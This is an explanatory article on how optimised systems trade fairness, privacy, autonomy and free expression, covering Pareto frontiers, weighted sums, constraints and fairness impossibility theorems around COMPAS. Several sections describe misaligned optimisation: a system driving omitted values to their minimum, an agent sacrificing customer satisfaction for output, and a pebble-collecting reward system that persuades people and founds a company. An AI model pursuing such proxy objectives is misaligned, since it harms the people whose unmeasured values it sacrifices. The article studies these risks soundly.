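# Value conflicts in optimised systems: fairness, privacy, autonomy and freedom of expression as competing objectives

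## What does it mean for a system to trade one value against another?

An optimised system is a computer program that picks whichever option scores best on a stated measure. Banks use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and social media companies use them to choose which posts each user sees. People also want these systems to treat them fairly, respect their privacy, leave them in charge of their own choices and let them speak. Often a designer can get more of one of these only by accepting less of another. The finished system will deliver a particular amount of each, whether or not anybody thought about what the amounts should be.

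### The terms of optimisation

Suppose a social media company wants its feed, the stream of posts it shows to a user, to show people what interests them. Its engineers cannot measure interest directly, so they use clicks as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a value. They then write an objective function, the formula whose result the system makes as large as possible. In the simplest version, this is the expected number of clicks per 100 posts shown.

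Now suppose the company also wants to give little-known authors a fair chance of finding readers. As a proxy for that, it counts how many of the 100 posts come from accounts with few followers. The engineers have four ways of ordering the feed to choose from, with invented numbers:

| Ranking | Clicks per 100 posts | Posts from small accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 26 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 40 |
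| D | 19 | 22 |

There is no reason to choose D, since B is better on both objectives. Moving between any two of A, B and C improves one objective and worsens the other. These three make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no objective can be improved without worsening another. The table alone is not enough to choose among them.

One way to choose is to set a weight, a number that says how much one objective counts against another when the engineers add them together. If the score is clicks plus *w* times the number of posts from small accounts, ranking A wins at *w* = 0. At *w* = 0.3, A, B and C score 33, 33.5 and 32, so B wins, and at *w* = 0.5 C wins with 40. B overtakes A at *w* = 4/15, or about 0.27, because moving from A to B loses 4 clicks and gains 15 posts. Another way is to impose a constraint, a limit that an option must meet whatever its score. Requiring at least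 20 posts from small accounts rules out A, and B has the most clicks of the remaining rankings.

In the narrow sense, then, a trade between values is a move along the frontier, in this case exchanging 4 clicks for 15 posts from small accounts. The company may not have intended this trade. Engineers who looked only at clicks would have released ranking A, acting as if a post from a small account were worth less than about 0.27 of a click. That figure is an upper limit on their implied weight, which is the weight a choice reveals whether or not anyone stated it.

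### Four values and their stand-ins

Both columns of the table hold proxies for values, and it matters how far these are from the values themselves. In *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, a report for the Nuffield Foundation (a British charitable trust), Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) describe values as goals and ideals that people endorse on reflection and defend to one another. They deny that an observer can infer values from people's market behaviour. On that account, a click cannot be a value, because it is only a piece of behaviour.

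Fairness can be provisionally defined as treating like cases alike and giving people what they are due. Philosophers disagree about which similarities matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some also hold that a system can be unfair to a person simply by being inaccurate or opaque, regardless of how it treats everyone else. The disagreement has practical consequences, as in Whittlestone and colleagues' example of a program that makes healthcare decisions. An egalitarian would check whether it gives all groups of patients equal outcomes. Someone who puts the worst-off first would accept wider gaps and a worse average if the worst-off group did better. Someone who ties fairness to free choice would have to decide whether smoking is a free choice.

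Privacy is, roughly, a person's control over information about themselves and over other people's access to them. This combines two definitions that scholars have defended separately, and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on privacy gives several more, including accounts based on human dignity or intimacy. The debate continues in Solove (2026), a response to the legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo, which defends a "taxonomic" approach that treats privacy as a family of related things against an "essentialist" one. Solove thinks the choice of approach often affects whether people get any protection. Views of privacy also differ between cultures. Whittlestone and colleagues note that Confucian thought has traditionally given individual privacy less attention than modern Western ethics does, though they warn against assuming that everyone in a tradition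 shares one concept.

Autonomous people govern themselves, acting on reasons and motives that are their own and not the product of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) separates two families of conditions for autonomy. Competency covers capacities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity concerns whether a person's desires are in some sense their own. This raises a problem, because a manipulated person may sincerely endorse desires that someone else gave them.

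Freedom of expression is the freedom to tell others what one thinks and to hear what they have to say, with a presumption against coercive restrictions on either. Philosophers largely agree that the law should protect it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, they disagree about what justifies the presumption (the interests of listeners, those of speakers, or the needs of democracy) and what is enough to override it.

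Designers use proxies for values because they cannot put the values themselves into an objective function. They can represent fairness by the gap between two groups' error rates, privacy by the chance of picking out one person's record from published data, autonomy by a note that the user ticked a consent box, and freedom of expression by a count of posts wrongly removed. These measures carry information, but a user who ticks the box without reading the terms satisfies the proxy for autonomy while exercising hardly any. The count of wrong removals also depends on somebody's judgement about which removals were wrong.

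### Predictions and their errors

Many systems have a further layer of uncertainty, because they work from predictions. Suppose the same company wants to remove abusive posts. A program gives every post a prediction score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the post is abusive. Someone at the company then sets a decision threshold, and the program flags for removal whatever scores above it. Here are invented counts for 1,000 posts, of which 100 really are abusive. (That share, 10%, is the base rate.)

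| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive and flagged | 80 | 55 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives) | 60 | 5 |
| Abusive but missed (false negatives) | 20 | 45 |
| Harmless and left alone | 840 | 895 |
| Precision | 80 of 140 (57%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |

A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a case wrongly missed. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the program flagged correctly. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the program wrongly flagged. At the lower threshold, the program wrongly flags 60 of the 900 harmless posts, a false positive rate of about 7%, but 43% of the posts it flags are harmless. Both figures are correct, and a company that wanted to reassure its users would presumably quote the lower one.

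Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents the wrongful removal of 55 harmless posts but lets through 25 more abusive ones. Choosing a threshold therefore also means trading the freedom of people who post against the protection of people whom abusive posts would hurt. Anyone who prefers the higher threshold on these numbers is treating one missed abusive post as no worse than 2.2 wrongful removals. A better program would make fewer errors of both kinds, but unless it made none, someone would still have to choose a threshold.

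An error is harder to define for a forecast than for a judgement such as whether a post is abusive, which has a right answer once people agree on a definition. If a program gives a prisoner a 0.7 chance of reoffending, the score may be accurate, in that seven in ten people with that score reoffend, even if this prisoner never does.

### Why agreed principles do not settle the matter

By 2019 many organisations had responded to worries about AI by publishing principles. Several thousand researchers and others signed the Asilomar AI principles of 2017, Google published a list in June 2018, and Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, put the number of such initiatives at 84 or more. The lists overlap a good deal, with wide agreement that AI should serve the common good and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy.

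Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that this agreement gives a designer little guidance, partly because the principles are vague. Almost anybody can support "the benefit of humanity" because it commits them to almost nothing, and people who all endorse fairness disagree about what it requires. More precise wording would not be enough, because principles that are each reasonable conflict when someone applies them to a case. For example, a House of Lords committee held it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Some programs diagnose medical conditions more accurately than doctors but may be unable to give such an explanation. Taken literally, the committee's rule would keep those programs out of hospitals, and patients might die as a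 result, a risk the rule does not mention. Whittlestone and colleagues conclude that lists of principles risk postponing debates that they appear to have settled.

Their remedy is to name the tensions. By a tension they mean any conflict between important values or goals in which it appears necessary to give up one to realise the other. They think four are central:

- using data to make services better and more efficient, against the privacy and autonomy of individuals;
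- using algorithms to make decisions and predictions more accurate, against fair and equal treatment;
- the benefits of personalised services and information, against solidarity and citizenship;
- using automation to make life more convenient, against self-actualisation and dignity.

They do not present the four conflicts as a complete list, and none of the four involves freedom of expression. Each sets a benefit of the technology against a value that it may damage. The Nuffield report by Whittlestone and colleagues has a longer table, which includes at least one conflict of a different sort, between privacy and transparency. A full account of how a program reached its decision may expose the personal data behind it. An ethics code would tell a designer to protect both privacy and transparency. A list of principles helps least in this kind of case, because the designer can cite it for either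 answer.

Whittlestone and colleagues grant that principles still have several uses. A short list gives people from different fields a common vocabulary, works as a checklist, and can be the starting point for standards and regulation. Sometimes a principle is narrow enough to guide action directly, such as companies' commitments not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, though a principle that specific covers only one sector and has many dissenters. Defenders can add that principles change what a profession takes for granted well before anyone turns them into rules. Medicine is the usual example. Mittelstadt recounts that the American Medical Association's code of 1847 put a paternalistic duty to benefit patients first, and that the profession came to give much more weight to patients' autonomy over time.

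Mittelstadt doubts that AI development will repeat this history. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and they work under legal duties to the patient, with review boards and licensing bodies that turn principles into practice and punish breaches. AI developers have no such shared aim and mostly owe their duties to shareholders. This seems a good reason to doubt that principles alone will change developers' behaviour, but it does not weaken the more modest case for using principles as a vocabulary and a checklist. Neither use is much help to the engineers choosing between rankings A and C, however. Mittelstadt points out that no order of priority among principles is universally accepted. Even engineers who sincerely care about both columns of the table still need a weight or a constraint.

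### Three kinds of conflict

How a designer should handle a tension between two values depends on why they conflict. In the Nuffield report, Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish true dilemmas, dilemmas in practice and false dilemmas.

Some value conflicts follow from logic. In 2016, computer scientists published a proof that if one group has a higher base rate of reoffending than another, then except in unusual cases no risk score can be equally predictive for both groups and also have the same error rates in both. More data will not resolve this conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect. Whittlestone and colleagues count such rival definitions of fairness among the true dilemmas, but their main illustration is Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. Antigone has no way out, but her conflict does not follow from logic alone, because the king could have withdrawn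 his order. Their "true dilemma" therefore seems to cover more than conflicts of logic.

Other conflicts exist only because of the limits of present technology or resources. Accuracy competes with transparency, for example, because the most accurate models tend to be complicated and therefore hard for people to understand. No one has proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Whittlestone and colleagues treat its extent as an open empirical question and cite early methods that make models more transparent without making them less accurate.

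Some conflicts are only apparent, because a third option would serve both values. A company may say that its service requires users to give up some privacy without having checked whether it could provide the service another way. For example, a weather app may record each user's exact position when the name of the town would produce the same forecast.

In the feed example, an apparent conflict puts the company at D, where it can move to B and gain on both counts. If the limit is technological, the company is on the frontier, and research may push the frontier outwards, but research cannot do this if the conflict is logical. Real cases can mix all three kinds of conflict, and designers often do not know at the outset which kind they face, so a claim that one value must give way to another needs evidence.

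When a conflict depends on present technology, timing also matters. A hospital can adopt a diagnostic program now and accept some loss of patients' privacy, or it can wait for a method that needs less data. Waiting is also a trade, because patients who fall ill in the meantime go without the better diagnosis. Whittlestone and colleagues suggest using the technology where the trade-offs are relatively unproblematic and funding research on the rest.

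## How does maximising a single number settle conflicts between values?

An optimised system resolves every conflict between values by comparing two options and choosing the one with the higher score. How much of each value survives depends on whether the designers left it out of the objective function, gave it a weight, or protected it with a constraint.

### Leaving a value out

Engineers who counted only clicks ended up with the feed that showed the fewest posts from small accounts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. The attributes all draw on the same scarce resources, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective function that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving its score for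 as long as it can.

If the machine settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective function will be at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that does count. This would raise its score, so the state would not be final. This holds even if the gain is tiny and the loss is large, because the omitted attribute has an implied weight of zero.

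Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. Only revenue and engagement quality go into the objective function, because they are easier to measure. If these two start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, the total is 17.6. As the system moves resources towards the two measured attributes, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The system keeps going because its own score is still rising, and it ends with about 7.1 of each measured attribute and, if the minimum is zero, none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell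 found the same rise and fall whichever two attributes they put in the objective function. An early rise in overall value is therefore weak evidence that leaving an attribute out is harmless.

Another theorem in the paper shows that the loss can be as large as you like if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, replies that attributes may not be able to fall that far, and that the theorem doesn't cover measures of value that have a lower limit. In Neth's example, the value of a world is its happiness *x* plus its beauty *y*, and resources limit it to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each.

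Neth gives a different condition under which maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would have. Some feature that the proxy omits must currently be above its minimum, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present one. This test is more useful to a designer, who can ask, for instance, whether any version of a service with no privacy at all would be better than the current one. Neth notes that these results concern the long run and do not establish how soon the damage comes.

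They also depend on the values competing for something, such as money, attention or screen space. A value left out of the objective may not be harmed if the two share no resource. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) think competition is normal in public institutions, where resources for acting on a prediction are finite.

### Setting a rate of exchange

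An objective function can include every value and still fail to protect them all. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its objective rises with the number of meals served and with customer satisfaction, and the agent has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients let it serve more meals but leave customers less satisfied. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible outcomes is bounded, every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some objective function that rises with both attributes. This includes the point where the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and customers have no satisfaction at all. An agent that chooses this point still has satisfaction in its objective, but trades it for meals at a rate the restaurant's owners would not accept.

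The theorem shows that such objective functions exist but, as Cross and colleagues make clear, not that training is likely to produce one. The result is also partly reassuring, because maximising an objective that rises with every attribute at least leads to the frontier, where no attribute can be increased without reducing another.

Scalarisation combines several objectives into one number so that every pair of options can be ranked. Its simplest form, a weighted sum, makes the rate of exchange between objectives explicit. Suppose a company scores designs for a voice assistant from 0 to 100 on usefulness and on privacy. If usefulness has weight *w* and privacy has weight 1 − *w*, then gaining one point of usefulness makes up for losing *w*/(1 − *w*) points of privacy. At *w* = 0.75, that is three points, whether the design starts with 90 points of privacy or only 3.

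The company has three designs, again with invented numbers:

| Design | Usefulness | Privacy | Weighted sum, *w* = 0.49 | Weighted sum, *w* = 0.51 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 20 |

A and C are each worse than B on one value, so neither dominates it, and all three are on the Pareto frontier. Yet no choice of weights gives B the highest weighted sum. B always scores 50, while A scores 20 + 70*w* and C scores 90 − 70*w*. A beats B whenever *w* is above 3/7, and C beats B whenever *w* is below 4/7. Every possible weight meets at least one of these conditions.

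The same result follows without algebra. The point halfway between A and C is (55, 55), which is better than B on both values. Whatever the weights, its score is the average of A's and C's, so at least one of those two must beat B. Mathematicians call a frontier that dips inwards like this non-convex. *Divide and Learn* (2026) states the general result that a weighted sum can reach only the frontier points on the convex hull, roughly the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the options.

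In the same example, a small change in the weight can change the choice drastically. When *w* rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the company switches from C to A, and privacy drops from 90 to 20. Probably nobody's view of how much privacy matters is precise enough to justify that. A designer who tried many weights and looked only at the highest-scoring design for each would see two extreme designs and might conclude that no compromise was available.

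A different scalarisation, which ranks designs by the lower of their two scores, selects B, with 50 against 20 for the other two. Engineers often use a related rule, named after the mathematician Chebyshev, which picks the option whose largest shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With an ideal of (90, 90), the largest shortfall is 40 for B and 70 for the other two. The company can also weight the shortfalls. B then wins if the weight on usefulness is between about 0.36 and 0.64, C wins below that range, and A wins above it. These rules can also give awkward results. For example, ranking by the lower score puts a design at (50, 50) ahead of one at (49, 100).

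How often this matters in real systems is less clear. According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), most methods that train systems by trial and error on several objectives use weighted sums for their simplicity, but a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule did best when the frontier was highly non-convex. In *When Visual Privacy Protection Meets Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Hui, Wu and colleagues studied a real conflict between privacy and usefulness by training a program to remove details such as faces and skin colour from people's images before they go to a commercial AI model, while leaving enough for the model to do its job. Training on a weighted sum gave worse results than training that concentrated at each step on whichever goal was further from its ideal. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frontier's shape, because they could calculate the training signal for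 privacy directly but had to estimate the one for usefulness, and they think that imbalance also hurt the weighted sum.

In *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), however, which tested ways to reduce bias in a model's predictions, weighted sums traced much the same frontier as a method that can reach the dips, although they needed more attempts. *Harmony Harness* (2026) adds that the choice of rule matters only when objectives really trade off. In one of its tests, the search ended with a single design that was best on both objectives. Designers should therefore check whether the problem with B occurs, which they can do by plotting the options before choosing any weights.

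### Buying a severe loss with a large gain

Even when the frontier has no dips, a weighted sum lets a large gain on one value compensate for a severe loss on another. Suppose the company gives usefulness and privacy equal weight and considers a fourth design at (100, 1). Its weighted sum is 50.5, so it beats B, although it has almost no privacy. Somebody who sees only the total cannot tell which value was sacrificed. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that the reward scores used to train language models have this defect, because a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious breach of safety.

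Compensation is sometimes reasonable. Most people would accept slightly less privacy for a much more useful service, which a rule against all compensation would forbid. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, set out when a single score is a fair summary. The objectives must be measurable, comparable and the same across contexts, and trading them must be legitimate. They think the last condition often fails, and that a helpful answer does not make violating someone's privacy acceptable.

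Changing the formula can make compensation harder without ruling it out. If the company multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, B gets 2,500, A and C get 1,800 each, and the design at (100, 1) gets 100. A point of privacy then counts for more as privacy becomes scarcer. The product is still a single number, so compensation at a constant rate comes from using a weighted sum rather than from using a single number.

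### What a limit costs

A designer who requires at least 50 points of privacy never has to say how much usefulness a point of privacy is worth, but the constraint still implies a rate of exchange. The Lagrange multiplier gives this rate. It is the rate at which the best achievable score changes as the limit moves, or roughly how much the score would gain if the limit were one unit looser.

In the content recommender example, raising the resource limit from 100 to 101 would raise the best possible total from 20 to about 20.1, so the limit's multiplier is 0.1. The same number appears in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of the best state. When all four attributes are at 5, a small increase in any one of them adds a tenth as much to the total as it uses in resources. If one attribute gave a better return than another, moving resources to it from the other would raise the total, so at the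 best state the returns must all be equal, and their common value is the multiplier.

A limit on a value also has a multiplier. Suppose a company can choose among a continuous range of designs, and the greatest usefulness it can achieve with a privacy score of *p* is 100 − *p*²/100.

| Privacy required | Best usefulness | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 75 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 36 | 1.6 |

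A company that requires 50 points of privacy chooses the same design as one that maximises usefulness plus 1.0 times privacy. The multiplier is the weight that the requirement implicitly gives to privacy. If the company requires 80 points, it acts as if a point of privacy were worth 1.6 points of usefulness, whether or not it would have agreed to that figure. If a requirement doesn't change the choice of design, its multiplier is zero.

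A limit and a weight that lead to the same choice today can lead to different choices when circumstances change, because a limit fixes the amount of a value, while a weight fixes how much usefulness the company will give up for one more point of it. Suppose any given level of privacy now reduces usefulness by twice as much, so that the best usefulness is 100 − *p*²/50. The company with the limit keeps 50 points of privacy, its usefulness falls from 75 to 50, and its implied weight doubles to 2. The company with a weight of 1.0 cuts privacy to 25 and has 87.5 points of usefulness.

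Limits and weights also stop matching where the frontier dips, because a limit can select a design there that no weight can. Among designs A, B and C, this is true of B. If the company requires 20 points of privacy, it can use A. If it requires 21, it has to switch to B and loses 40 points of usefulness, but it can then raise the requirement to 50 without losing any more.

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that constraints usually do more to determine an outcome than any optimisation within them. For example, they say a doctor's practice depends more on regulations and the state of medicine than on the doctor's own decisions. If they are right, someone who reads only a system's objective function may miss most of how the system trades one value against another. Whether some limits should hold however much they reduce the objective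 is a question about rights, which a constraint's multiplier does not settle.

### Is one number enough?

The best-known dispute about maximising a single number comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a number called the reward, which it receives at each step. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as ways of maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it put them and mislead its rivals. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and discovered new opening moves and learned to play safe when ahead.

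Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that such a reward is both inadequate and dangerous. Their technical objections are that weighted sums miss solutions in the dips of a frontier, and that some preferences cannot be expressed as a single number. Their safety objection concerns an example from Silver and colleagues, in which a system rewarded for each round pebble it collects might in time learn to understand tides, persuade people to help and set up a company. Vamplew and colleagues find this uncomfortably close to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up every available resource. The danger again comes from omission, since a reward for pebbles leaves out everything else that people care about.

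The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues make a claim about where abilities come from, and explicitly separate it from the older hypothesis that rewards can express every goal. Even if their claim is true, a highly able system could still trade values in a way nobody would accept. Vamplew and colleagues show that a weighted sum can be a bad guide to what people want, but their argument about dips does not count against single numbers in general, because the lower of the two scores is also a single number, and maximising it selects B.

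A single number can represent any consistent and complete preferences over a finite list of options. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or regards them as equally good. Someone who likes B best, then A, then C can score them 3, 2 and 1. If preferences are incomplete, the number will still rank every pair, including those on which the person has no view. Whether people's values allow a complete ranking is a harder question.

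Strict priority is the standard example of a preference that is hard to capture in a single number. Suppose someone compares designs on privacy first and considers usefulness only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, then 101 times privacy plus usefulness reproduces this ordering exactly, but the formula fails when there is risk. It makes a 1% chance of losing one point of privacy worth taking for two points of usefulness, and a person with a strict priority would refuse that trade. Such a person rejects what decision theorists call continuity, which implies that a small enough risk of a bad outcome is always worth taking for some gain. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which a single reward is not enough and the system needs two, ranked in order.

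Rewards that arrive step by step have to meet a further requirement. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a 2023 proof by Bowling and colleagues that a reward depending only on the current situation can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how preferences treat time. Some reasonable aims fail this test unless the system keeps extra records. Suppose a company wants to maximise the lower of its yearly totals for usefulness and privacy. If it scores 100 for usefulness and 0 for privacy one day, then the reverse the next, both totals rise by 100, but adding up each day's lower score gives zero.

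These results show when a suitable number exists, but not how to write it down. Kloumann and Tygert note that anything can be described as maximising a function that equals 1 for what actually happens and 0 for everything else. Silver and colleagues likewise grant that, for any behaviour, some reward could induce it. Neither observation helps a designer who has to choose the formula before seeing what it does.

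Vamplew and colleagues' more persuasive argument is therefore the practical case for keeping the scores separate for longer. They propose that a system work out the best behaviour for many possible trade-offs, that someone choose among these, and that people review the results and adjust the choice. Such a system could adapt quickly when priorities changed, report what it had given up, and refer unfamiliar trade-offs to a person. It would still need some rule for choosing, because the company can release only one of designs A, B and C, and their separate scores don't determine which.

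## Why can a risk score not be fair in every sense at once?

Engineers need a way to measure fairness before they can give it a weight or protect it with a constraint. Risk scores have several reasonable measures of fairness, and a program that does well on one usually does badly on another. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica made this widely known with *Machine Bias*, its investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

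Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, added that defendants COMPAS rated high risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) put those rates at 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's account of its methods. Chouldechova (2017) examined the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found that both sides were right.

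*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later showed that a data processing mistake had raised the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision figures but barely affects the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### What each definition protects

A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. A stricter version requires the score to equal that probability, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 reoffend. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why calibration is desirable. If a score of 0.7 meant a higher risk for men than for women, a judge would have an incentive to treat a man with that score more harshly than a woman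 with the same score.

Equal precision, which Northpointe defended, is similar to calibration but applies to the decision to flag someone. It requires that the same share of flagged people in each group reoffend. A calibrated score can fail this requirement, because one group may have more of its flagged members just above the threshold and the other more of them far above it.

Equal false positive rates mean that people who will not reoffend have the same chance of being labelled high-risk in each group. They have done nothing to justify the label, so their group should not make them more likely to get it. Equal false negative rates mean that people who will reoffend have the same chance of escaping the label in each group. In a courtroom, this rules out extra leniency for one group. In a hospital, where a high-risk label leads to treatment, it means that sick patients in one group are no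 more likely to go untreated than those in another.

Equal selection rates require the program to flag the same share of each group, whatever its members go on to do. The idea is that groups should share benefits or burdens in proportion to their size. Chouldechova thinks this suits hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. If base rates differ, even a program that never made a mistake would flag a larger share of one group than another.

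### The arithmetic of two groups

Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group 50% will reoffend, and in the second 20% will. In both groups, the program flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 75% of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
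| Missed | 200 | 80 |
| Correctly left alone | 400 | 760 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 16% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B. The program is no harsher on group A by either of the measures it equalises. At 75% precision, there is one wrong flag for every three correct ones. Group A has more people who will reoffend, so it gets more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones. It also has fewer people who will not reoffend, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

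Chouldechova's identity states this in general. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *Np* will reoffend, and the program correctly flags *Np* × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

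FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2 for group A and 0.25 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.05 for group B. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates can be equal only if their base rates are equal (or if the program makes no wrong flags or no correct ones).

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a score with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The gap ProPublica found was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

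Suppose the program lowers group A's false positive rate to 5%, to match group B's, and keeps its precision at 75%. It can then wrongly flag only 25 people in group A and correctly flag only 75, so it misses 85% of that group's reoffenders but still only 40% of group B's. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20%, to match group A's, is impossible at the same precision, because 160 wrong flags would require 480 correct ones and only 200 people in the group will reoffend. Equalising selection rates would lower precision in group B. If the program flags 400 people there, as it does in group A, at least half of those flags will be wrong.

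All this takes the base rates as given, but for COMPAS they are rates of recorded reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, policing accounts for part of the difference in base rates and part of what the program learns.

### The theorem and its exceptions

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict remains when scores are used directly instead of a flag. Their theorem uses calibration in the strict sense and replaces the two error rates with average scores. People who will reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who will not. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

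The idea of the proof takes a few lines. If ten people have a calibrated score of 0.7, their scores add up to 7, and on average 7 of them reoffend. Adding up over every score, the total for a group must equal the number of its members who will reoffend, which is 500 for group A and 200 for group B. Let *x* be the average score of people who will not reoffend and *y* the average of those who will, the same in both groups. Then:

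- for group A, 500*x* + 500*y* = 500, or *x* + *y* = 1;
- for group B, 800*x* + 200*y* = 200, or 4*x* + *y* = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *x* = 0 and therefore *y* = 1. Everybody who will reoffend has a score of 1 and everybody else has 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist. For example, giving everyone the base rate as their score would meet all three conditions, but it would not help a judge distinguish between individuals.

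The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a panel of human experts. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Adding more criteria doesn't solve the problem either, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair.

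In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculate how much unfairness must remain in a score, requiring only that it be calibrated for the population as a whole. For a yes-or-no outcome, they add up three gaps between two groups. The first is the difference in how often the outcome occurs among people with the same score, and the other two are the differences in average score among people with the outcome and among people without it. Each gap has a weight that depends on how many people it affects and how far the groups overlap there. The weighted sum always equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the two groups are represented among people with and without the outcome. Elzayn and Goldin call this product the total unfairness budget.

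In the example, suppose the program gives flagged people a score of 0.75, and unflagged people 0.33 in group A and about 0.10 in group B. These scores are calibrated, and their mean squared error is about 0.155. Group A makes up 71% of those who will reoffend and 38% of those who will not, a difference of 0.33. Multiplying this difference by the error gives a budget of about 0.051. Because the scores are calibrated, the whole budget takes the form of differences between the groups' average scores. Among people who will not reoffend, the average is 0.42 in group A and 0.13 in group B. A designer could narrow that gap by making the scores less well calibrated, but the budget would shrink only if the predictions improved.

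The identity covers net unfairness, so a gap that favours one group can cancel a gap that favours the other. Elzayn and Goldin do not suggest that this is morally acceptable. They also show that the impossibility need not extend to outcomes that vary by degree. In their counterexample, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the program's only information is whether it is above or below one half. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half both groups have the same distribution of outcomes. Scoring everyone in the upper half 0.75 and everyone in the lower half 0.25 then meets every condition, although the groups' averages differ and the predictions are far from perfect.

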